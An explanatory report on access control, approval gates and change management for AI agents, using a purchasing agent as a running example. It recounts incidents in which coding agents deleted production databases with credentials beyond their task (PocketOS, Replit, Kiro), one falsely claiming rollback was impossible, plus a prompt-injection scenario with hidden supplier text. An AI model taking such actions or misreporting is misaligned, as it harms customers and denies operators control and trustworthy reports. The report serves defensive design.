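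| | Permitted suppliers | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's rights | Alder, Brightwell, Castle | EUR 20,000 |
| Agent's ceiling | Alder, Brightwell, Delta | EUR 5,000 |
| Grant for the chairs | Brightwell, Castle | EUR 4,500 |
| Effective permission | Brightwell | EUR 4,500 |

Only Brightwell appears on all three lists, and the lowest of the three amounts applies, so the agent can order chairs from Brightwell for EUR 4,200. Doyle asked for Castle and may buy there herself, but the agent can't order from Castle because the company hasn't cleared it to deal with that supplier. The agent can't order from Delta for her either. It buys there regularly for the IT department, but Doyle has no right to, and without a check on her rights she could use the agent to get around her own limits.

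Refusing an order from Alder is more debatable, because Doyle and the agent are both allowed to buy there, and Alder might have better chairs at a lower price. Under a narrow task grant, the agent still has to ask Doyle for a wider one. If this happens with every second order, people will start writing grants that include every supplier.

The rule needs adjusting when no user is present. If the agent reorders printer paper overnight, no user's permissions limit it, so the company should set a lower ceiling for unattended work, perhaps paper from one supplier for up to EUR 300. The rule also needs adjusting when the company wants an agent to do something the user cannot. For example, an employee who is not allowed to read the department's budget might reasonably ask an assistant whether a EUR 600 training course fits within it. A strict overlap between the agent's and the user's permissions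 would stop the agent from checking. The company can provide a separate operation that returns only yes or no, and add it to the employee's rights, instead of letting the agent read the budget for anyone who asks.

Combining pieces of data that a user may read separately may also reveal more than the company intended. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user may see the combined answer. Doyle might have permission to read every supplier contract, while only the finance director may see the company's total negotiating position. The three sets don't settle this, because each separate read is within them.

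### Grants that state parameters

An ordinary OAuth scope cannot express the effective permission in the table. It is a fixed label, and the company would need a different label for every combination of supplier and amount. NIST reports that concerns about such coarse, static scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9396. It replaces or supplements the label with a structured description of the rights. Once the authorisation server has worked out the overlap, the description for the chairs might be:

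```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "locations": ["https://purchasing.example.com"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "suppliers": ["Brightwell"],
    "category": "office chairs",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "4500.00" },
    "max_orders": 1
  }
]
```

RFC 9396 defines the first three fields and leaves the others to whoever designs the `purchase_order` type. If no other rule applied, the broad scope and this grant would give different answers to the same requests:

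| Request | `orders:create` | Grant with parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs from Brightwell, EUR 4,200 | allow | allow |
| Chairs from Alder, EUR 4,000 | allow | deny |
| A second order from Brightwell, EUR 4,200 | allow | deny |
| Chairs from Brightwell, EUR 4,200, sent to a private address | allow | allow |

The last row shows a mistake in the grant. It restricts suppliers and amounts but not the delivery address, so the agent can enter any address. The company could add a rule for the address, or have the purchasing system take the address from its own records and ignore what the agent supplies. The second option seems better, because a parameter that the agent cannot set needs no rule. Someone still has to go through every field of an order and consider what a wrong value could do.

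The purchasing system also has to help enforce the limit of one order. A token doesn't change when the agent uses it, so the system has to record that an order has already gone through. Many companies will also own software that recognises only the old scope. They can put a gateway in front of it, but an ordinary API gateway may not be enough. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that such gateways typically allow or refuse access to a whole service, whereas companies usually need to control whether an agent may email a particular recipient or move a particular amount. The gateway has to read the contents of each request to do that.

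### Checking each action

A permission that was correct when granted can become wrong while the agent is running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that handles customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on authorisation decisions saved at start-up, and nothing rechecks them, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

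The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for every request at a central policy decision point, a component outside the agent that allows or denies each action under written rules. When the purchasing agent submits the chair order, a gateway holds it and sends the decision point the identities of Doyle and the agent, the operation, the supplier and the amount. The decision point checks the request against Doyle's current rights, the agent's ceiling and the task grant, and the gateway then forwards or rejects the order. If Doyle's transfer to marketing takes effect at 14:02, an order at 14:03 would fail even though her token, issued at 14:00, is valid until 14:05.

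This works only if a network rule or the purchasing system itself rejects orders that don't come through the gateway. The gateway also has to forward exactly the order that the decision point checked, or the agent could get approval for EUR 4,200 and change the amount afterwards. *Five Primitives* argues that checks inside the agent's own program are weaker, because a fault or a careless update can disable both the agent and the check that restrains it.

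AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the messages between gateway and decision point. The gateway sends a subject, an action, a resource and any relevant context, and the decision point returns a yes or no. A company could then use a gateway from one vendor with a decision point from another, but it would still have to write the rules. For these rules, Booth and colleagues are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, resources and policies as a connected graph and can update the policy in response to events.

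Checking every action adds a delay to each one, and if the decision point fails, the system must either stop the agents or let them act unchecked. Aurite AI's system stops them, so an ordinary outage blocks all requests. This is an inconvenience for chair orders, but a company that uses an agent to block an ongoing cyberattack might choose to let it act unchecked.

The decision point also needs the parameters of each action, which may include customer names or prices. The paper warns that denying actions by default does not limit this disclosure. If an administrator makes one more field visible to the policy engine, no action is refused as a result, so nobody gets a warning. A company that buys its decision point as an outside service should check which fields leave its systems.

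Per-action checks do make it easier to stop an agent mid-job. The same system checks a kill switch each time it authorises an action, so an administrator can block the agent's next action without waiting for the credential to expire. The switch cannot recall an order that has already gone to the supplier.

### Rights that expire and shrink

Under least privilege, how long an agent holds its rights matters as much as which rights it holds. The agencies advise limiting an agent's entitlements to particular resources, operations and times, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. When a sub-task needs extra rights, the system should revoke them as soon as the sub-task ends. Doyle's grant could expire when the agent places the order or at 17:00, whichever comes first. If the agent hasn't ordered the chairs by then, it has to ask for access again.

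Rights should also shrink each time one agent delegates to another, so a sub-agent's grant must be a subset of its parent's. For example, if the chairs task includes permission to order and to read Brightwell's prices in the contract database, the purchasing agent should give a sub-agent that compares quotes only the right to read those prices, for ten minutes. The authorisation server can enforce this limit during the token exchange. Enforcement cannot be left to the agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would forbid agents to modify their own privileges at all.

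Spending limits need more than this subset rule. If the purchasing agent passed its right to place one order of up to EUR 4,500 to two sub-agents, neither would have more authority than its parent, but together they could spend EUR 9,000. The company has to divide the limit between them, or have the purchasing system subtract every order from a shared balance.

Services further down the chain may not receive details of the original request. The contract database, for example, receives a query for prices but no indication that the request was about chairs. Once the Transaction Tokens specification is finished, a token could carry this context, and the database could reject a query about Delta's laptop prices as unrelated to Doyle's task.

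### What permissions can do about prompt injection

Booth and colleagues ask separately which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit its impact. Permissions can only limit the impact, because the decision point checks the action the agent proposes and does not affect how the model reads a supplier's email.

Suppose a quotation from Brightwell contains hidden text telling the agent to buy EUR 12,000 worth of laptops from Delta. The agent submits the order, but it fails because the supplier, the product and the amount all fall outside the grant. Now suppose the hidden text tells the agent to choose the most expensive chairs it can buy from Brightwell for under EUR 4,500. The agent has again been manipulated, but this order passes every check.

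An agent can also cause harm without making a purchase. If it may read competitors' quotes and write to Brightwell, an injected instruction could make it email the competitors' prices to a permitted recipient. A rule can check an email's address far more reliably than its contents. The company could lower this risk by splitting the work. The agencies suggest separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries. A reader agent might extract prices and delivery dates from suppliers' emails but have no right to send messages or place orders. A second agent would receive only the extracted figures and place the order. The figures could still be false, but a price field has much less room for an instruction.

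The company could also reduce an agent's rights after risky events. For example, once the purchasing agent has opened an email from outside, a rule could withdraw its right to change suppliers' bank details for the rest of the task. The agencies recommend a similar protocol that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. That only helps if the system detects the behaviour, whereas opening an outside email is easy to detect.

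Permissions are worth setting for agents even though they control only what an agent can access, not how it uses that access. A reader's comment below NIST's post argues that identity and access management therefore cannot simply be extended to agents, but permissions for employees have the same limitation. A buyer with a EUR 4,500 limit can waste the full amount, and the limit still caps the loss. Such a cap is particularly useful for an agent that regularly reads emails from strangers.

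A more serious problem is that an agent may find credentials nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or use orphaned credentials to gain more privileges. The calculation of E then covers only the access the company knows about.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers receive them. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody had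 asked for a deletion. The agent used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but Railway's API also accepted it for the command `volumeDelete`, and the volume held live customer data.

Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he thought the most recent usable backup was three months old. Rental customers were arriving for cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. But Railway restored the database from separate disaster backups that it kept off-site. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Railway also confirmed the recovery in an email to Live Science, which published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Retellings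 based only on Crane's first post therefore exaggerate the permanent damage.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it had an administrator's full powers, and that customers could not limit one by operation, environment or resource. Railway's reply came from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He lists four kinds of access:

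| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Workspace token | one workspace |
| Project token | one project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | the particular permissions a user grants to an outside application |

PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of these. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, written by someone who does not use Railway, gives Crane some support. It describes a test of the steps for creating a project token and reports that Railway never offered a way to limit the token's scope.

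Crane seems to be wrong that all Railway tokens had the same reach, but right that the permission options had a gap. Workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions none that can edit domains without also being able to delete volumes. He presents OAuth, the only option with finer permissions, as a feature for outside applications. A token for the staging environment would probably have prevented the accident. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, it would have needed a production token, which might have let the agent delete the same volume. Limiting the token to specific operations as well as a specific environment would have protected the volume in both cases.

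Written instructions did not stop the agent either. Crane says that both Cursor's own rules and PocketOS's project rules warned against destructive commands. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion is better evidence for Crane's argument that instructions to the model are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

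Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API, according to its product notice of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. These changes would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, but they don't reduce the token's permissions. An agent with the same token could still request the deletion, and the delay wouldn't help if the agent copied customer data to someone else.

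Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, lets users select the projects an agent can reach and offers a fixed set of tools. He goes too far in claiming that an agent therefore cannot go rogue. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly with a token it found on the developer's machine, and using the MCP server does not remove old tokens from people's files.

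Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's response. The public account therefore comes mainly from Crane and Railway, who each had reasons to emphasise the other's mistakes. PocketOS could have reduced the risk without waiting for its vendors by finding and revoking long-lived tokens in its files, and by running the coding agent in a sandbox containing only the files and credentials for the staging task.

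## When should a person approve an agent's action?

The purchasing agent's permissions let it order office chairs for EUR 4,200. An order of desks for EUR 8,400 is above its ceiling, but the company may well need the desks. The company could raise the ceiling for every order, or it could use an approval gate, which makes the agent wait while a person reviews the desk order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the task grant.

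### Limits, second signatures and separation of duties

Approval limits carry over to agents with little change. A company that requires a manager's approval above EUR 5,000 can keep that limit and have its policy decision point return "ask a person" as well as "allow" or "deny". Where the company requires a second signature, the purchasing system can require approval from two different people before it accepts the order. Separation of duties takes more work, because the system needs a record of which people are responsible for which agents.

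*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies a simple version of the rule by barring authors from publishing their own documents. The system that changes a document's status enforces this, rather than the user interface, so a faulty or altered client program can't skip the check. The equivalent in purchasing is that whoever requests an order must not approve it.

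That comparison fails once employees have agents. Suppose Ruth Doyle requests the desks, and an assistant agent that handles her email approves the order under its own identity. The order passes because the two names differ. But Doyle can tell her assistant what to do, so she has in effect approved her own purchase. Even if she never mentions the desks to it, the assistant is a poor check on her because its job is to help her.

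The system should instead compare the people behind each side:

H(request) ∩ H(approval) = ∅

H is the set of people who can direct the principals involved, including the user an agent acts for, its owner and anyone who can edit its instructions. Nobody is allowed to be in both sets. For the desks, H(request) contains Doyle and the head of procurement, who owns the purchasing agent and could change its instructions. The head of procurement would have been the obvious approver for a human buyer's order, but can't approve this one. The request could go to Paul Renner, a finance manager, instead. A small company may have no eligible approver, and would then have to remove someone's right to edit the agent or accept a documented exception.

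An agent running under Renner's account could also defeat the gate by clicking "approve" for him. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) requires a signature that a device produces only after verifying the person, for example by fingerprint or PIN. It is a draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, not an adopted standard.

### Approval by another agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. However, Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, repeats an industry warning that agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through each other, which amounts to self-approval.

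A second agent helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two agents each miss 10% of bad orders. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of bad orders get past both. If they run the same model and read the same misleading email from a supplier, they may miss the same orders, and close to 10% would still get through. Using a different model should help, and using different information probably helps more. A reviewing agent that looks up Brightwell's prices in the contract database doesn't have to rely on the prices the purchasing agent reports. The purchasing agent must also be unable to instruct the reviewer, change its rules or choose which reviewer gets the order.

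If the finance department owns the reviewing agent and wrote its rules, finance answers for the agent's approvals, because each one applies a decision that finance made in advance about a class of orders. An advance decision seems adequate for printer paper, but it shouldn't count as the second signature on a major contract, where the company wants a second person to have considered that particular contract.

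### Choosing which actions to gate

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare catalogue prices | low | moderate | nothing to undo | allow |
| Order from an approved supplier, up to EUR 5,000 | moderate | low | usually, before dispatch | allow, review a sample |
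| Order above EUR 5,000 | high | low | partly | person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | high | moderate | rarely, after payment | person approves |
| Change its own permissions | high | unknown | uncertain | deny |

Multiplying the ratings into a single score would be a mistake because, on a scale of one to five, a rare disaster (five times one) would score the same as a frequent, trivial problem (one times five), and only the disaster needs a person's approval. Likelihood is also the hardest rating to estimate for a new agent, so an operator without test results might reasonably treat it as high until there are some.

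*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies approval rules in a fixed order. Deny rules come first, then rules that allow low-risk actions. Any other action, including one that nobody anticipated, goes to a person. The action categories need some care, because broad ones delay safe actions and very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

A company can sometimes make an agent's actions reversible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends explicit approval before irreversible or high-value transactions, and it also recommends cancellation periods in contracts. If Brightwell agreed to accept cancellations for 48 hours, the company might raise the limit below which orders need no approval. The agent could place orders faster than people could cancel them, so the company would still need to cap how many the agent can place in the meantime.

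The classification has to be based on facts from outside the agent. A gate that checked what the volume contained would have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion, but one that relied on the agent's guess about staging would have treated it as minor.

For the same reason, the agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Jing tested the alternative by telling three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then having them judge a set of proposed actions. Overall, the models let 78% of the dangerous actions through, and they often gave different answers when asked about the same case several times. This is a single-author preprint, and the models were judging test cases rather than carrying out tasks, but a written instruction would have to perform far better than that to be relied on to decide when approval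 is needed.

A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. An agent might ask one manager to approve a new supplier and another to approve a change to its bank details, then place an order small enough to need no approval. Together, these steps send money to a company nobody has checked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving single actions cannot reveal such a combination, and that even with a full log, someone would have to reconstruct it. The paper proposes showing the approver the combined consequence. In this example, the second manager would see that the same agent had added the supplier an hour earlier.

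### Binding an approval to one action

If Renner approves "the desks for Doyle" in a chat message, he hasn't fixed the price, the supplier or the delivery address. The agent could change any of them afterwards, or place the order twice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this problem for electronic payments. A bank that applies strong authentication to a payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The bank may accept the resulting authentication code only once, and only for that amount and payee.

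The regulation covers payment providers and not a company's internal approvals, but the same method works for the desks:

1. The agent submits the complete order, and the gateway holds it before anything reaches the supplier.
2. The gateway computes a fingerprint of the order, a short value that changes if any character of the order changes.
3. Renner sees the supplier, items, amount and delivery address, which the gateway takes from the held order and not from the agent's summary.
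4. He approves, and the approval service signs a record containing the fingerprint.
5. The purchasing system recomputes the fingerprint, checks the record, marks it as used and places the order.

The record might contain:

```json
{
  "action": "purchase_order.create",
  "order_hash": "sha256:9c1e...44b",
  "requested_for": "ruth.doyle",
  "approver": "paul.renner",
  "exp": 1793631600,
  "jti": "approval-58213"
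}
```

The approval expires at 15:00 UTC on 2 November 2026. If the agent raises the amount to EUR 8,900, the fingerprint no longer matches. If it submits the order again, the purchasing system finds that `approval-58213` has already been used. Developers can easily miss these points. An early version of Jing's software checked the description of an action but not the exact content that would run, so someone could swap the content after approval. A later version let an agent reuse an approval. Tests revealed both faults after design review had missed them.

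The agent has to wait while Renner decides. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a checkpoint where the system halts and saves the state of the run. It recommends two automated tests. One checks that the halt comes before any side effect, and the other checks that the agent responds correctly after a simulated approval and after a simulated rejection. If Renner is on holiday, the request should either expire and count as refused or pass to a deputy who also satisfies the separation rule.

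A refusal also has to cover later attempts at the same action. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests from an agent, which then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* would forbid an agent from using another tool or agent to get around a denial. For the desks, the gateway would have to record Renner's refusal and apply it to an order that a sub-agent submits ten minutes later.

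### Consent fatigue

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 400 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If the company requires approval for only 5% of the actions, the person has 20 to review, which takes 10 minutes at the same pace. Even at three minutes each, long enough to open the quotation and check the price, the reviews would take only an hour.

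Too many requests also make each approval less meaningful. NIST compares this to attacks on multi-factor authentication, which requires a tap on the user's phone as well as a password. An attacker who has stolen the password keeps sending login prompts until the user gives in and taps "approve". An agent that asks too often has the same effect, even if it isn't malicious, because users learn to click "allow" to keep their work moving. NIST warns that the approvals then undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide. For example, the log shows that Renner approved the order, even though he never read it.

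The most detailed measurements come from the AI company Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Neither post gives the sample or the period. The rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of them were safe.

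A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

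The decline fits consent fatigue, but even fairly fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts may not be enough. The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. A finance manager who is responsible for the budget might do better. A company can test this by occasionally sending its approvers a harmless fake order that they should refuse.

Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Its earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), followed interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist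 anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of the reports the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not its effect on the files. Reports of damage can't show how often automatic approval goes well, but they support the recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a prompt should state whether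 the action can be undone.

### Plans approved in advance

An agent can ask for approval less often by asking once for the whole task. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Microsoft (2026) describes a version with four steps: the agent declares its intended actions, a person or system approves them, the software checks each action against the plan as the agent works, and a final check confirms that everything matched. Doyle's plan might be to get three quotes for desks, choose the cheapest that arrives by 20 November, and order from Brightwell or Alder for at most EUR 8,500.

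People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of the permission requests. This gap may overstate how much more carefully people review plans, because users can reject a plan over taste, such as preferring another way to organise the code. The figures also don't show whether people spot dangerous plans, because nobody planted any to test this.

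A plan protects the company only if software enforces it. A plan as vague as "Buy suitable desks" would permit almost anything, and an approval given at 9:00 can't account for a misleading email that arrives at 11:00. The decision point can use the supplier and amount in Doyle's plan as limits, but a separate check is needed to confirm that the agent chose the cheapest quote. If the agent has to depart from the plan, it should request a new approval.

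Standing approvals extend the idea to repeated actions. The EU payment rules let banks skip strong authentication for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, but not when the customer creates or changes the list. They also exempt remote payments of up to EUR 30, as long as such payments since the last check total no more than EUR 100 or number no more than five. A company could apply both rules to its agent and set its own limits. The agent could then reorder paper from a trusted supplier without asking, but it couldn't add a supplier, and a series of small orders would eventually require a person's approval.

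### Sampled review and automated reviewers

In the example above, 380 of the 400 daily actions pass without approval. Reviewing a random 5% of them the next morning means checking 19 actions, which takes just under 10 minutes at 30 seconds each. A single bad order has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times in a month, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find patterns in an agent's behaviour, but it is unlikely to stop a particular loss. It suits actions the company can still reverse when the reviewer gets to them.

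An automated reviewer can check every action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that uses a second AI model. Simple rules first allow harmless operations such as reading files. The model then runs a fast check on every other action and uses slower reasoning only on those the check flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, where most injected instructions would arrive. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts a person.

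In Anthropic's first evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would be wrongly blocked once or twice a day. The reviewer also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that sample is too small to give a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some cases when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

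The automated reviewer did much better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding an average tester would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the reviewer let through. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. Anthropic also sells the product, ran most of the analysis itself and used a model to grade the sessions.

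These results support replacing routine human approval of coding commands with an automated reviewer. They provide much less support for doing the same in purchasing, where a bad order may look exactly like a good one unless the reviewer knows the supplier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Similarly, an engineer in its *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated reviewer for all his own coding, but switches back to checking each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

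## How does change management work when agents make changes and are themselves changed?

An approval gate covers a single action, such as Ruth Doyle's order for desks. A change to the purchasing system affects every later order, so it goes through change management. If the company wants the system to add import duty to order totals, an employee requests the change, and a team assesses it, writes the code and tests it on a copy of the system. Someone who didn't write the code approves the change, and after the release the team checks whether it worked.

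Some changes go through a shorter process. A routine change, such as renewing a website's security certificate, can follow a procedure that was approved once and doesn't need new approval each time. An emergency change, such as fixing a security flaw that attackers are already using, can go ahead with one manager's approval and be fully assessed afterwards.

The matching official control is CM-3, configuration change control, in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* reproduces its requirements. An organisation must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change with explicit attention to security and privacy, and document its decision. It must then implement the approved changes, keep records for a period it sets, and monitor and oversee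 the process. NIST's explanatory notes, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, extend the control to unscheduled and unauthorised changes.

CM-3 applies to agents as it stands, because its requirements don't depend on a human making the change. Speed is harder to deal with. The notes mention change advisory boards, which are committees that review proposals, but a board that meets weekly can't keep up with an agent that proposes forty changes a day. The organisation will probably have to treat more changes as routine, so it will need to define its routine categories more carefully.

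Tarleton State University's *CM-3* requires system owners to set out how they classify and prioritise changes and handle emergencies. An agent shouldn't classify its own changes, because it could skip the assessment by calling one an emergency. If the company wants an agent to act overnight, it can approve a few reversible steps in advance, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous release. The agent would have to wake an engineer for anything else.

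### The Replit and Kiro incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

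No technical control enforced the warnings. Unknown to Lemkin, Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent doing development work could delete customer records. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development and called this unacceptable.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, as LatestLY shows. He might have given up on recovering the data if he had believed the agent. A company's recovery procedure should therefore come from its own tests and documentation.

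Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its restore function and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation addresses the main cause. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. A policy decision point could enforce one by denying every write to production between two dates, regardless of the agent's instructions.

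The cause of Amazon's incident is more contested. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's account, the newspaper's four unnamed sources said Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it.

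Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and denies that AI caused it. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

These accounts are compatible, since the misconfigured role could explain why the deletion was possible and Kiro's plan could explain why it happened. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a sensible repair for a test system that nobody is using, but it interrupts a live service.

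Amazon added safeguards after the event, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it. This suggests a gap in change control as well as in permissions. Amazon points out that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but developers who authorise their own agents' changes are still reviewing their own work.

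The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. According to The Decoder, Amazon had said earlier that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon's postmortem is internal.

### Separate environments, tested backups and staged release

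Test and production environments need separate credentials. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but found a token that also worked in production. It is safer to give production credentials only to a release system that tests and installs approved changes. The coding agent can submit its import-duty code to that system but can't install it. The agent works on a copy of the database with invented customers, so a deletion there does little harm.

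A backup is tested only when someone has restored it and checked the result. The test should measure how long the restoration takes and how much recent data is missing. If the company backs up its purchasing database at 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 17:00, the backup lacks 15 hours of orders. The suppliers still have those orders, so after the restoration the purchasing agent might place them again. Someone has to compare the restored database with the suppliers' confirmations before the agent resumes work. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to change or delete the backups.

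Staged release limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed. The company might use the new import-duty calculation for 5% of orders on the first day, 25% on the second and all of them on the third, and automatically restore the old calculation if too many totals look wrong. This doesn't work for every change. A change to the database's structure often takes effect for everyone at once, so the team needs a tested way to reverse it before starting.

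### More changes than people can review

A company can have all of these safeguards and still release bad code because nobody read it properly. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

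Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not explain the whole increase. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI use multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

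Those percentages understate the change because the total also grew. The table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate and assume that the volume and review figures have the same starting point.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
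| Without a human review | 11 | 99 |

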